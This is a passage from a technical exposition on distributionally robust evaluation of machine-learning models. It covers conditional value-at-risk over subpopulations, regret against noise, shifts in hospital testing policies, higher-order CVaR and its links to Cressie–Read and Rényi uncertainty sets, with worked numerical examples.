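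Conditioning on Z restores the lost information because μ(Z) is a group's error rate, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a second model is wrong on 20% of cases in every group. At α = 0.20, the CVaR of individual errors is 0.85 for the model in the example and 1.00 for the second, which matches their order in overall accuracy. With the four groups as core attributes, the values are 0.40 and 0.20, so the second model has the lower CVaR despite being less accurate overall.

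Hu and colleagues took this route. They let the proportions of chosen categories shift while the cases within each category stayed the same. If the shift is small and its size is the average squared deviation of the likelihood ratio from 1, limited to δ, the worst-case error rate is

$$e+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(e_z-e)^2},$$

where e_z is the error rate in category z and p(z) its share. The second term is the spread of error rates between categories. For individual errors the corresponding spread is √(e(1 − e)), which depends only on e.

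In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used a different divergence to limit the shift, and in one set of comparisons they used the class labels as categories. On a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, ordinary training gave an error rate of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% for the worst mix of classes. Training against shifts in the class mix gave 18.7% and 19.1%, respectively. Training against arbitrary reweightings of individual cases gave 15.4% and 30.4%, almost the same as ordinary training. The user has to supply the categories. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, finer types within a class, or the time and place of collection, since cases collected together are likely to become more or less common together.

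Zhai and colleagues avoid the 0–1 result without choosing any attributes, by making the classifier random. Suppose five models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and no two are wrong on the same case. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.10. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, the expected loss on any case is at most 0.2, and so is the CVaR. This method also replaces the loss with a conditional expectation, here over the random choice of model. It is an improvement if what matters is each person's risk before the draw, but the system makes as many mistakes on average as before.

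### Noise that no model can remove

Individual losses also reflect randomness in the labels. Suppose the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2 in every case. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.22 when the likelier outcome occurs and 1.61 when the other does, so the CVaR of its individual losses at α = 0.20 is 1.61. A model that predicts about 0.61 and 0.39 has a CVaR of 0.93 and looks safer, even though its probabilities are wrong and its average loss is higher (0.59 against 0.50).

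The second pair of probabilities comes from Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They fix the threshold η in the minimum formula for CVaR at 0.5 and find that these probabilities minimise the expected excess. More generally, they prove that the true probabilities stop being optimal when some outcomes, but not all, have losses above the threshold. This suits their purpose, because a doctor may want a forecast that leans towards a rare and severe outcome. But it is a defect in a measure meant to show which people a model serves badly, because the worst 20% here consists of people whose less likely outcome occurred.

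Conditioning on the input removes this defect. The true probabilities minimise the expected cross-entropy at every input. Lowering μ(Z) anywhere cannot raise its CVaR, so a model that predicts the true probabilities has the lowest possible CVaR of μ(Z). The same holds for any Z coarser than the input.

Noise remains a problem when some regions are noisier than others. Where the labels are effectively coin flips, no model can have an expected cross-entropy below ln 2, about 0.69, or an error rate below 50%. If a tenth of the population lies in such a region and the best possible model is nearly perfect elsewhere, the model's worst-case subpopulation loss at α = 0.10 is still 0.69. More training would not reduce this loss, even though it looks like a failure of the model.

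A natural reply is to subtract the lowest expected loss that any model could achieve on each group and take the CVaR of the remainder, the regret. In the four groups, with cross-entropy as the loss again, suppose that most of group C's loss comes from noise:

| Group | Share | Mean loss | Lowest achievable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
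| C | 8% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| D | 2% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When ranked by loss, the worst 10% consists of groups C and D, with an average loss of 0.60. Group C makes up four fifths of it, and no developer could reduce that group's loss much. When ranked by regret, the worst 10% consists of group D and part of group B, with an average regret of 0.26.

Oren and colleagues needed this correction for their language models. News is less predictable than restaurant reviews, so its cross-entropy stays higher however good the model is. With plain cross-entropy, the topic method trained almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories and did poorly on reviews. They therefore subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of its entropy, the lowest cross-entropy that any model of that topic could reach. They estimated it with a separate bigram model for each topic, which predicts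 each word from the one before it. A bigram model is far from the best possible, but only the differences between topics matter, so an error of the same size on every topic does no harm.

Regret, the model's loss minus the lowest achievable loss, can be misleading when the error in estimating the achievable loss varies between groups. If a weak baseline put the lowest achievable loss of group D at 0.95 instead of 0.10, the group's regret would fall to 0.05 and the measure would miss the model's worst failure. Baselines are likely to be weakest on small groups, where they have the least data. The lowest achievable loss also depends on the recorded features. Labels that look random given a short questionnaire may be predictable from a blood test, and subtracting the apparent noise then hides a group's need for better data. Bounding regret also doesn't bound the loss itself, and patients in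 group C still get predictions with an average loss of 0.50. Regret is more useful for deciding where to improve a model, but deciding whether to use the model on certain patients requires the loss.

### The assumption that conditional loss stays fixed

The CVaR of μ(Z) bounds the model's average loss on a new population Q under two conditions. No value of Z may be more than 1/α times as common as in the test, and the expected loss given Z must stay the same:

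$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell\mid Z]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid Z].$$

The second condition is plausible if the second clinic in the example hires more staff and sees twice as many patients, who reach it in the same way as before. The mix of the four groups changes, but younger patients at that clinic are still the same kind of patients, so the model's expected loss on them stays the same.

An example in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows how the condition can fail. Half of the patients have a disease. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, so an order is evidence of disease. In a simplified version of the example, the model's only input is whether a doctor ordered the test, and it predicts the correct probability of disease, 73% with an order and 27% without. Its expected cross-entropy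 is 0.58 in both cases. With the test order as the core attribute, the worst-case subpopulation loss is therefore 0.58 at every level.

At another hospital that uses the model, doctors test 73% of healthy patients as well. Half of the tested patients there are sick, and so are half of the untested ones. The model's probabilities are now wrong for everyone, and its average loss is 0.81. This exceeds the supposed worst case of 0.58 because the change in testing altered the expected loss given the test order.

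The bound holds again once Z includes disease status. The order and the disease status together determine the loss, which is 0.31 when they match and 1.31 when they do not, so a change in testing can change only how common each combination is. The share of healthy patients with a test grows most, from 13% to 37% of the population, a factor of 2.7. At the corresponding level, α = 1/2.7 ≈ 0.37, the worst-case subpopulation loss is 1.04, which is above 0.81.

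If Z consists of the input and label together, it determines the loss, so the conditional loss given Z stays the same under any shift that only reweights cases. Coarser attributes give a lower worst-subpopulation loss, but using them requires more confidence that the conditional loss will stay the same. The choice has to be based on knowledge of how the new population will differ, because the test data come from one population and cannot confirm that the conditional loss will stay the same in another.

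### Fixing some variables while others shift

Finer attributes also allow subpopulations that a given change could never produce. For example, a new testing policy changes who gets a test but does not change patients' ages. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, evaluated a real diagnostic model under shifts in all its input features together. The ages in the worst-case 60% subpopulation differed substantially from those of the actual patients.

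Their method splits the variables into three sets. Write F for those whose distribution stays fixed, M for those that may shift given F, and V for the rest. The distribution of the data factorises as

$$P(F)\,P(M\mid F)\,P(V\mid M,F),$$

and only the middle factor changes. To keep F fixed, a subpopulation of share α must contain the same share α of the cases at every value of F. The worst one therefore takes the worst share α separately at each value, and its average loss is

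$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(M,F)\mid F\big)\big],$$

where the inner CVaR covers only the cases that share a value of F. With no fixed variables, this is the ordinary worst-case subpopulation loss with M as the core attributes. Fixing variables can only lower the value, since it adds a constraint.

When the age mix of the four groups is fixed but the clinic that patients attend may shift, the worst fifth of younger patients (α = 0.20) consists of all of group D and some of group A, with an average loss of 0.225. The worst fifth of older patients comes entirely from group C, with a loss of 0.50. Weighting these losses by the shares of younger and older patients, 72% and 28%, gives 0.30, compared with 0.40 when both age and clinic may shift.

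Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from emergency-department records. Using 10,000 patients at one hospital, they fixed demographics and disease status, let the ordering of a laboratory test shift, and computed the model's accuracy on the worst subpopulation of each size. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at that hospital and 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. The worst subpopulation at the first hospital reached the 23% ordering rate when it made up 39% of patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate for a subpopulation of that size.

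This result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the comparison used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the level. Who is in the worst subpopulations may be more useful to know than the match in accuracy. As these subpopulations got smaller, the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened, which suggests caution in using the model in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

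### Limiting shifts by their parameters

Thams and colleagues object that a plausible share α is hard to choose for shifts of this kind, because a modest-looking value can imply an absurd policy. In their testing example, 27% of sick patients go untested and 27% of healthy patients get a test. With disease status fixed, the worst 20% of the sick are therefore all untested, and the worst 20% of the healthy are all tested. A share of 20%, or any other share below 27%, thus describes a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

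They propose to describe the shift by a few parameters and limit those instead. In the example, they add δ₀ to the log-odds of a test for healthy patients and δ₁ for sick ones. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so adding 2 raises a probability of 27% to 73%, the same change as at the hospital where the bound of 0.58 failed. If both parameters must stay between −2 and 2, the most harmful policy tests 73% of healthy patients and 27% of sick ones. The simplified model's loss is 1.04 under that policy and 1.31 under the absurd one. A user who finds even this policy implausible can require the two rates to move together, or allow larger changes for one group than for the other. The method can also shift several variables at once, such as the age mix and the testing policy.

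Finding the worst parameters is hard in general. Reweighting the test data gives an estimate of the loss under each candidate shift, but the estimate is noisy when some weights are large. A search for the highest estimated loss therefore tends to pick a shift with a large estimation error. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters around zero shift, which they can maximise quickly.

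One comparison of the quadratic method with the search by reweighting used a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic images of faces, with 31 parameters governing attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The classifier's accuracy was 91.2%. Over 100 simulated test sets, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered it to 87.4% on average, compared with 88.9% for the reweighting search, and it found the more harmful shift in 96 of them. The quadratic method predicted an accuracy of 86.3% under its own shifts, about one point too low, while the reweighting search predicted 82.1% under its own, nearly seven points too low. One typical shift made older women bald in 11% of images instead of 5%, which points to the associations the classifier relied on. The quadratic approximation is local, so its error can grow with the size of the shift.

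The parametric approach requires choosing which variables can shift and having a record of each one. In the face experiment, it covers changes in how often each attribute occurs, but not changes in how a bald or bearded face looks in an image. It also lacks CVaR's guarantee for unnamed groups. The CVaR of μ(Z) bounds the loss on every group of share α or more that Z can define. A limit on δ₀ and δ₁ bounds the loss only under changes in testing policy, so it gives no bound for younger patients at the second clinic.

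## Higher-order conditional value-at-risk and the shifts it covers

CVaR depends only on the average loss in the tail, not on how unevenly the losses there are spread. Suppose retraining the model in the four-group example lowers the loss on group D from 1.0 to 0.6 and raises the loss on group C from 0.5 to 0.6. The average loss is still 0.17 and the CVaR at α = 0.20 is still 0.40, although the highest group loss has fallen by 40%.

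Higher-order CVaR does respond to this change. It raises each loss's excess over the threshold to a power k, called the order, before averaging. It then takes the k-th root, which returns the result to the units of the loss:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,k}(\ell)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^k\big]\Big)^{1/k}\right\},\qquad 0<\alpha<1,\quad k\ge 1.$$

With k = 1 this is the minimum formula for CVaR. With k = 2 and α = 0.20, it gives 0.845 for the original model and 0.60 for the retrained one. For the original model, the expression in braces takes these values:

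| Threshold η | Root mean square excess | Divided by α | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 1.173 | 1.173 |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.707 | 0.907 |
| 0.4 | 0.089 | 0.447 | 0.847 |
| 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.408 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.354 | 0.854 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The best threshold is 0.437, compared with 0.2 for CVaR. For orders above 1, the best threshold is no longer a quantile of the loss at level α, because it depends on both how many losses exceed it and by how much.

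The order-k measure requires the loss to have a finite k-th moment. For example, if the share of cases with a loss above t falls like t^(−2.5), the order-2 measure is finite but the order-3 measure is infinite at every level. With squared error as the loss, order 2 requires a finite fourth moment of the prediction error. Losses with an upper limit satisfy the condition at every order.

As with CVaR, one can apply the formula to the conditional loss μ(Z) instead of ℓ.

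### Origins and names

*Higher moment coherent risk measures* (Krokhmal, 2007) introduced the family for portfolio selection and other decisions under uncertainty. "Coherent" means that the measures satisfy a standard set of conditions, one of which is that adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the measure. Krokhmal also showed that the measures are compatible with second-order stochastic dominance: if one loss distribution has a lower average than another under every increasing convex penalty, the measure is never higher for the first. This holds because the term (ℓ − η)₊ᵏ in the formula is an increasing convex penalty for each threshold η.

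The motive in finance was similar to that in the retraining example. Hu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *The conditional higher moment risk measure*, object that CVaR uses only the first moment of the tail losses and cannot be adjusted to different degrees of risk aversion. They study a version that applies the formula to one institution's losses given that another risk, such as the loss of the whole financial system, exceeds a high quantile.

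They also point out a link to an older measure from insurance, which Haezendonck and Goovaerts introduced in 1982. For power functions, that measure divides by the level inside the root:

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\Big(\frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^k\big]\Big)^{1/k}\right\}.$$

The two formulas agree when a = αᵏ, so a Haezendonck–Goovaerts measure with k = 2 and a 4% tail is the order-2 measure at α = 0.20.

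*Kusuoka Representation of Higher Order Dual Risk Measures* (2010) calls this family higher-order dual risk measures and expresses the measures through mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. Li and colleagues call the family higher-order conditional value-at-risk and use it to measure a model's performance across subpopulations of many sizes.

*Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance* (Pichler, 2024) allows any monotone norm of the excess in place of the k-th root of the k-th moment. This does not always produce a new measure. Replacing the mean excess in the CVaR formula with the CVaR of the excess at level a, and the divisor with b, gives the ordinary CVaR at level ab. For example, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 give the CVaR at level 0.20.

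### The worst case over shifted populations

CVaR is the highest expected loss over populations whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/α. For higher orders, the limit applies to a norm of the ratio:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,k}(\ell)=\max\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;:\;\left(\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)^{k_*}\right]\right)^{1/k_*}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

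The conjugate exponent k* is 2 when the order k is 2, and 1.5 when k is 3. As k falls to 1, k* grows to infinity and the norm becomes the largest value of the ratio, so the constraint becomes the one for CVaR.

The proof has the same structure as the one for CVaR, with Hölder's inequality in place of the bound on each weight. Hölder's inequality states that the average of a product is at most the k*-norm of one factor times the k-norm of the other. Write L for dQ/dP and take any Q that satisfies the constraint and any threshold η. Then

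$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}_P\big[L\,(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\;\le\;\eta+\|L\|_{k_*}\,\big\|(\ell-\eta)_+\big\|_k\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\big\|(\ell-\eta)_+\big\|_k.$$

So the total at any threshold is an upper bound on the expected loss in every allowed population. We still need to find a population and a threshold that make all three inequalities equalities.

The left inequality is an equality if Q contains no cases with losses below η. The middle one, Hölder's, is an equality when L to the power k* is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊ᵏ. Taking roots, and using k/k* = k − 1, gives

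$$L^*=\frac{(\ell-\eta)_+^{k-1}}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k-1}\big]},$$

where the denominator makes the weights average 1. These weights also vanish below η. For the last inequality, the norm of L* has to be exactly 1/α, which works out as

$$R(\eta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k-1}\big]}{\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k}\big]\Big)^{(k-1)/k}}=\alpha.$$

The slope of the total at η is 1 − R(η)/α. The threshold that minimises the total is therefore also the threshold at which the norm of L* equals its limit.

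A solution exists if fewer than a share αᵏ of cases have the highest loss. R(η) is close to 1 for very low thresholds, and by Hölder's inequality it is at most P(ℓ > η)^(1/k), which falls below α as η approaches the highest loss. R(η) therefore equals α at some threshold in between, and Hu, Geng and colleagues note that for k > 1 there is only one such threshold. If the share is αᵏ or more, the population made up only of those cases satisfies the constraint, so the measure equals the highest loss. This happened with the retrained model, whose highest loss, 0.6, applies to 10% of cases, more than 0.20² = 4%.

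For the original model at α = 0.20, the worst-case populations are very different for the two orders:

| Group | Share of P | Mean loss | Weight, order 1 | Share of Q*, order 1 | Weight, order 2 | Share of Q*, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| B | 20% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 5 | 40% | 3.9 | 31% |
| D | 2% | 1.0 | 5 | 10% | 34.5 | 69% |

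The expected loss in the order-2 population is 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 1.0 = 0.845, as in the table of thresholds. CVaR depends more on group C than on group D, while the order-2 measure depends more on D. Because the largest weight is 34.5, the order-2 population can make up at most 1/34.5, or 2.9%, of P, although α is still 20%.

### How the order shapes the weights

The worst-case weights are proportional to (ℓ − η)₊^(k−1). If two cases have losses 0.1 and 0.3 above the threshold, CVaR (k = 1) gives them equal weight. The second case gets three times the weight of the first for k = 2 and nine times for k = 3. A case whose loss is exactly at the threshold gets no weight for k > 1, but under CVaR it can have any weight from 0 to 1/α.

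The four groups show this pattern better at α = 0.50 than at 0.20, where order 3 puts all the weight on group D. The weights at α = 0.50 are:

| Group | Mean loss | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.54 | 4.82 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.00 | 9.90 | 20.5 |
| Threshold η | | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.029 |

Group D makes up 4% of the worst-case population for order 1, 20% for order 2 and 41% for order 3. The thresholds for orders 2 and 3 are below the lowest loss in the population, so even group A keeps some weight. For these orders, the worst case reweights the whole population towards higher losses instead of selecting from its tail.

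Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer (2025), in *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport*, offer another way to see the difference. They describe a risk measure by the distributions its weights may have, and match the highest weights with the highest losses. CVaR needs only one such distribution, in which a share α of the population has weight 1/α and everyone else has weight 0, so the losses determine only who gets the weight, not its size. For a higher order, the weights may follow any distribution on the non-negative numbers with mean 1 and a k*-norm of at most 1/α, so the losses also determine how concentrated the weights are.

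### A cap on every weight and a limit on their norm

At α = 0.20, CVaR limits each person's weight to at most 5. A group that makes up 0.1% of the test population can therefore make up at most 5 × 0.1% = 0.5% of the shifted population, however badly the model performs on it.

Order 2 limits the average squared weight to 1/α² = 25 but sets no cap on any one weight. Let p be the group's share of P and s its share of Q. The average weight is s/p inside the group and (1 − s)/(1 − p) outside it. Equal weights within each part keep the average square as low as possible, so the largest feasible s satisfies

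$$\frac{s^2}{p}+\frac{(1-s)^2}{1-p}=1+\frac{(s-p)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

Solving for s with p = 0.001 gives

$$s=p+\sqrt{p(1-p)\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}-1\Big)}=0.001+\sqrt{0.000999\times 24}\approx 0.156.$$

The group can therefore make up about 15.6% of the shifted population, 156 times its share of the test population. At order 3, it can make up about 49%.

The two kinds of limit also differ when several small groups grow at once. Suppose there are ten separate groups of 0.1% each. Under CVaR, all ten can reach 0.5% at the same time, for a total of 5%, because the cap applies to each case separately. Under order 2, one group can reach 15.6%, but that uses up the whole limit on the average square. If all ten grow equally, they can reach about 5% each, for a total of 49.7%.

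Order k covers every subpopulation whose share is at least αᵏ. To prove this, suppose that the likelihood ratio L of a subpopulation of share a is at most 1/a. Since L averages 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[L^{k_*}\big]\le\Big(\frac{1}{a}\Big)^{k_*-1}\mathbb{E}_P[L]=\Big(\frac{1}{a}\Big)^{k_*-1},$$

and taking the k*-th root shows that the norm is at most a^(−1/k). This is no more than 1/α if a is at least αᵏ. At α = 0.20, order 2 therefore covers all subpopulations of 4% or more, and order 3 all those of 0.8% or more. In the example, no group with a share of at least 4% can have a mean loss above 0.845.

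Some smaller subpopulations also satisfy the constraint, such as the one above with a share of 2.9%. Li and colleagues point out that their size has no lower limit. When the loss is unbounded, the worst-case weights for orders above 1 are also unbounded, so the worst-case population is not a component of P with any positive share.

Whether such shifts are realistic depends on how the model will be used. A patient group that makes up 0.1% of a national dataset might account for 15% of admissions at a specialist hospital. The same change seems unlikely at the hospital that supplied the test data. A cap is easier to discuss with users because it translates into a minimum group size. The norm has no comparable meaning, so it is harder to justify a particular value of α for the higher orders.

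### Cressie–Read and chi-squared balls

Much of the machine-learning literature describes the same uncertainty sets by a divergence and a radius. Duchi and Namkoong do so in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using the Cressie–Read family. They write k for the exponent of the divergence, which is different from the order k here, so call their exponent m. The divergence is the average over P of

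$$f_m(L)=\frac{L^m-mL+m-1}{m(m-1)}.$$

Since L averages 1, the average of f_m(L) is (E[Lᵐ] − 1)/(m(m − 1)). Requiring this to be at most a radius ρ is the same as requiring

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_P[L^m]\big)^{1/m}\le\big(1+m(m-1)\rho\big)^{1/m}.$$

This is the constraint for higher-order CVaR with m = k* and with 1/α equal to the constant on the right. The order is m/(m − 1), and every Cressie–Read ball with an exponent above 1 corresponds to exactly one order and level. One of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, for example, used ρ = 0.5 with three exponents:

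| Their exponent m | Order k = m/(m − 1) | α when ρ = 0.5 | ρ when α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.81 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.61 | 52 |

The last column shows that a radius can't be interpreted without its exponent. Conservatism increases with the order but decreases with k in Duchi and Namkoong's notation, so the direction of the scale is easy to get wrong. CVaR has order 1, which corresponds to k = ∞ in their family. Aigner-Horev and colleagues also use Duchi and Namkoong's k, so the exponent k/(k − 1) in their sample-size result is the order used here.

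At a fixed α, a larger exponent gives a smaller uncertainty set, because the norm of L cannot fall when the exponent rises. Duchi and Namkoong describe the ball as also shrinking at a fixed radius. Their description is a good guide for shifts that make some cases much more common, but it can fail for small radii. For example, a shift that removes 2% of the population and keeps the rest in proportion has a divergence of 0.0102 for m = 2 and 0.0052 for m = 4, so a ball of radius 0.006 includes it only for m = 4.

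As the exponent falls to 1 at a fixed radius, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of L log L. No finite order corresponds to it. The worst-case loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball is finite only if the average of an exponential of the loss is finite, which is a stronger condition than any particular moment being finite.

Order 2 corresponds to the chi-squared ball. The constraint E[L²] ≤ 1/α² is equivalent to

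$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)^2\big]\le\frac{1}{\alpha^2}-1.$$

Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of ½ in their definition of the chi-squared divergence, and other authors leave it out. For α = 0.20, the radius is 12 with the factor and 24 without it.

For small enough shifts, the order-2 measure equals the average loss plus √(1/α² − 1) standard deviations. Hu, Niu and colleagues obtained the same formula for error rates in 2016. At α = 0.50 it gives 0.17 + 1.73 × 0.162 = 0.45 for the four groups, which is exact because the threshold lies below every loss. At α = 0.20 it gives 0.96 instead of the correct 0.845. The formula's weights are linear in the loss over its whole range, so at this level group A would get a weight of −1.1, although a group's weight cannot be negative.

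## How the order and the level set conservatism

Higher-order CVaR increases as the order k rises and as the level α falls. A level of 20% is moderate at order 1 but extreme at order 3, so comparing orders fairly requires knowing which subpopulations each combination of order and level covers.

### Raising the order at a fixed level

For a given threshold η, the order affects only the k-th root of the average k-th power of the excess. Write x for the excess (ℓ − η)₊ and let j be an order lower than k. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

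$$\big(\mathbb{E}_P[x^j]\big)^{k/j}\le \mathbb{E}_P[x^k]\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \big(\mathbb{E}_P[x^j]\big)^{1/j}\le\big(\mathbb{E}_P[x^k]\big)^{1/k}.$$

The total at every threshold therefore rises with the order or stays the same, and so does the lowest total.

The increase comes from smaller subpopulations. As the previous section showed, order k covers every subpopulation with a share of at least αᵏ. For a whole subpopulation this limit is exact. A whole subpopulation contains all cases of certain kinds and no others, like group D or the patients of the second clinic. If its share is a, its likelihood ratio is 1/a inside and 0 outside, and the norm of the ratio is

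$$\big(a\cdot a^{-k_*}\big)^{1/k_*}=a^{-1/k}.$$

This is at most 1/α exactly when a is at least αᵏ, so α is not a subpopulation size when k exceeds 1. At α = 0.20, group D's share of 2% is below the 4% minimum for order 2 but above the 0.8% minimum for order 3. The measure first reaches group D's loss of 1.00 at order 2.43, where 0.20ᵏ falls to 0.02.

The same rule shows what happens as the order grows without limit. Suppose that the losses are bounded, with highest value M, and that α is below 1. For any small ε, some positive share p of cases has a loss above M − ε. Since αᵏ shrinks towards 0, it eventually falls below p. From then on the measure covers the subpopulation consisting of those cases, so it is above M − ε. It can never exceed M, because no population has an average loss above M, so it tends to M. (At α = 1 the measure equals the average loss at every order.)

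For the four groups, the measure takes these values, with the smallest whole subpopulation covered in brackets:

| α | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.19 (80%) | 0.29 (64%) | 0.37 (51%) |
| 0.50 | 0.24 (50%) | 0.45 (25%) | 0.64 (12.5%) |
| 0.20 | 0.40 (20%) | 0.845 (4%) | 1.00 (0.8%) |
| 0.10 | 0.60 (10%) | 1.00 (1%) | 1.00 (0.1%) |

Someone who is used to CVaR at 10% and keeps that level while moving to order 2 gets the worst loss in the population.

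### Orders compared at the same smallest share

To cover whole subpopulations down to a share a at order k, set the level to a^(1/k). For a = 20%, that is 0.20 at order 1, 0.447 at order 2 and 0.585 at order 3. The measure then takes the Haezendonck–Goovaerts form from the previous section, which divides by a inside the root. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, arrive at it from information theory. They start from the Rényi entropy of the likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP, a measure of how far Q is from P:

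$$H_q(L)=\frac{1}{q-1}\log\mathbb{E}_P[L^q].$$

With α = a^(1/k), the constraint on the shifted populations is that the k*-norm of L is at most a^(−1/k). Taking logarithms and multiplying by k, which equals k*/(k* − 1), turns this into

$$H_{k_*}(L)\le\log\frac{1}{a}.$$

The uncertainty set is a Rényi ball of order k* and radius log(1/a), where a is the smallest subpopulation share. The order of the measure determines which entropy defines the ball.

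This constraint also has a description in terms of cases. An average of Lᵠ over P is an average of Lᵠ⁻¹ over Q, so

$$e^{H_q(L)}=\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[L^{q-1}]\big)^{1/(q-1)}.$$

The right-hand side is a power mean of the likelihood ratio over the cases in the shifted population. At order 1 it is the maximum, so no kind of case may become more than 1/a times as common. At order 2 it is the ordinary mean. With a = 20%, some kinds of case may then become 11 or 20 times as common, as long as the ratio averages at most 5 over the shifted population. The power mean approaches the geometric mean as the order grows without limit.

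A power mean cannot fall when its exponent rises. The exponent here, k* − 1 = 1/(k − 1), gets smaller as k gets larger, so any population that satisfies the constraint at one order also satisfies it at every higher order. The measure therefore still increases with k. But the members of a whole subpopulation all have the same ratio, so its power means are all equal, and a higher order brings in no whole subpopulation smaller than a. It only adds populations with unequal weights. For the four groups at a = 20%:

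| Order k | Level α | Order k* of the ball | Measure | Share of group D in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | ∞ | 0.40 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.447 | 2 | 0.49 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.585 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 32% |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 55% |

The last row is the entropic value-at-risk, the highest average loss over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius log(1/a). For bounded losses it is also

$$\inf_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\Big(\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{t\ell}\big]+\log\frac{1}{a}\Big).$$

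The best t in the example is about 5.1, and the worst-case weights are proportional to e^(tℓ). Raising the order at a fixed level moves the risk measure toward the worst loss, 1.00, but with matched levels it moves only toward 0.67.

Pichler and Schlotter prove that the measure varies continuously with the order and lies between CVaR and the entropic value-at-risk. They also extend the family using Rényi entropies of order below 1, which give measures that are finite only for bounded losses and approach the largest loss as the order of the entropy nears 0. For bounded, non-negative losses, they show that the logarithm of the measure is a convex function of k*, which bounds the measure at one order by its values at neighbouring orders. Order 3 has k* = 1.5, halfway between the entropic value-at-risk and order 2, so the measure at order 3 is at most √(0.67 × 0.49) ≈ 0.57. Its actual value is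 0.54.

Papers differ on which number they report as the level. For the four groups, an order-2 measure "at 20%" is 0.49 in Pichler and Schlotter's convention and 0.845 in the convention of Pichler's later paper on stochastic dominance.

Even when the levels nearly match, the order can change which model performs best. A Cressie–Read ball with exponent m and radius ρ covers whole subpopulations down to a share of (1 + m(m − 1)ρ)^(−1/(m − 1)). Duchi and Namkoong derive this threshold in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their simulation uses ρ = 0.5, which gives shares of 53%, 50% and 52% for orders 3, 2 and 4/3. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points and tested them under increasing rotations of the rule that generates the labels. Ordinary training gave the lowest average loss with no rotation, but the ranking reversed under large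 rotations, where order 3 did best.

### Two tails with the same CVaR

The effect of the order is easiest to see by comparing two models with the same CVaR. Both have a loss of 0.1 on 80% of cases. On the remaining 20%, the first model has a loss of 0.4. The second has a loss of 0.3 on 19% of all cases and 2.3 on the last 1%, where it gives the correct class a probability of 0.10. The average loss on the worst 20% of cases, which is the CVaR at that level, is 0.40 for both.

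| Tail | Average loss | CVaR | Order 2 | Order 3 | Entropic value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rare extreme | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

All the risk measures in the table use a = 20%. The model with the flat tail has a value of 0.40 at every order because the subpopulation with the highest loss already makes up 20% of the population, and no reweighting can raise the average above the highest loss. In the other model, a higher order can shift more weight to the 1%.

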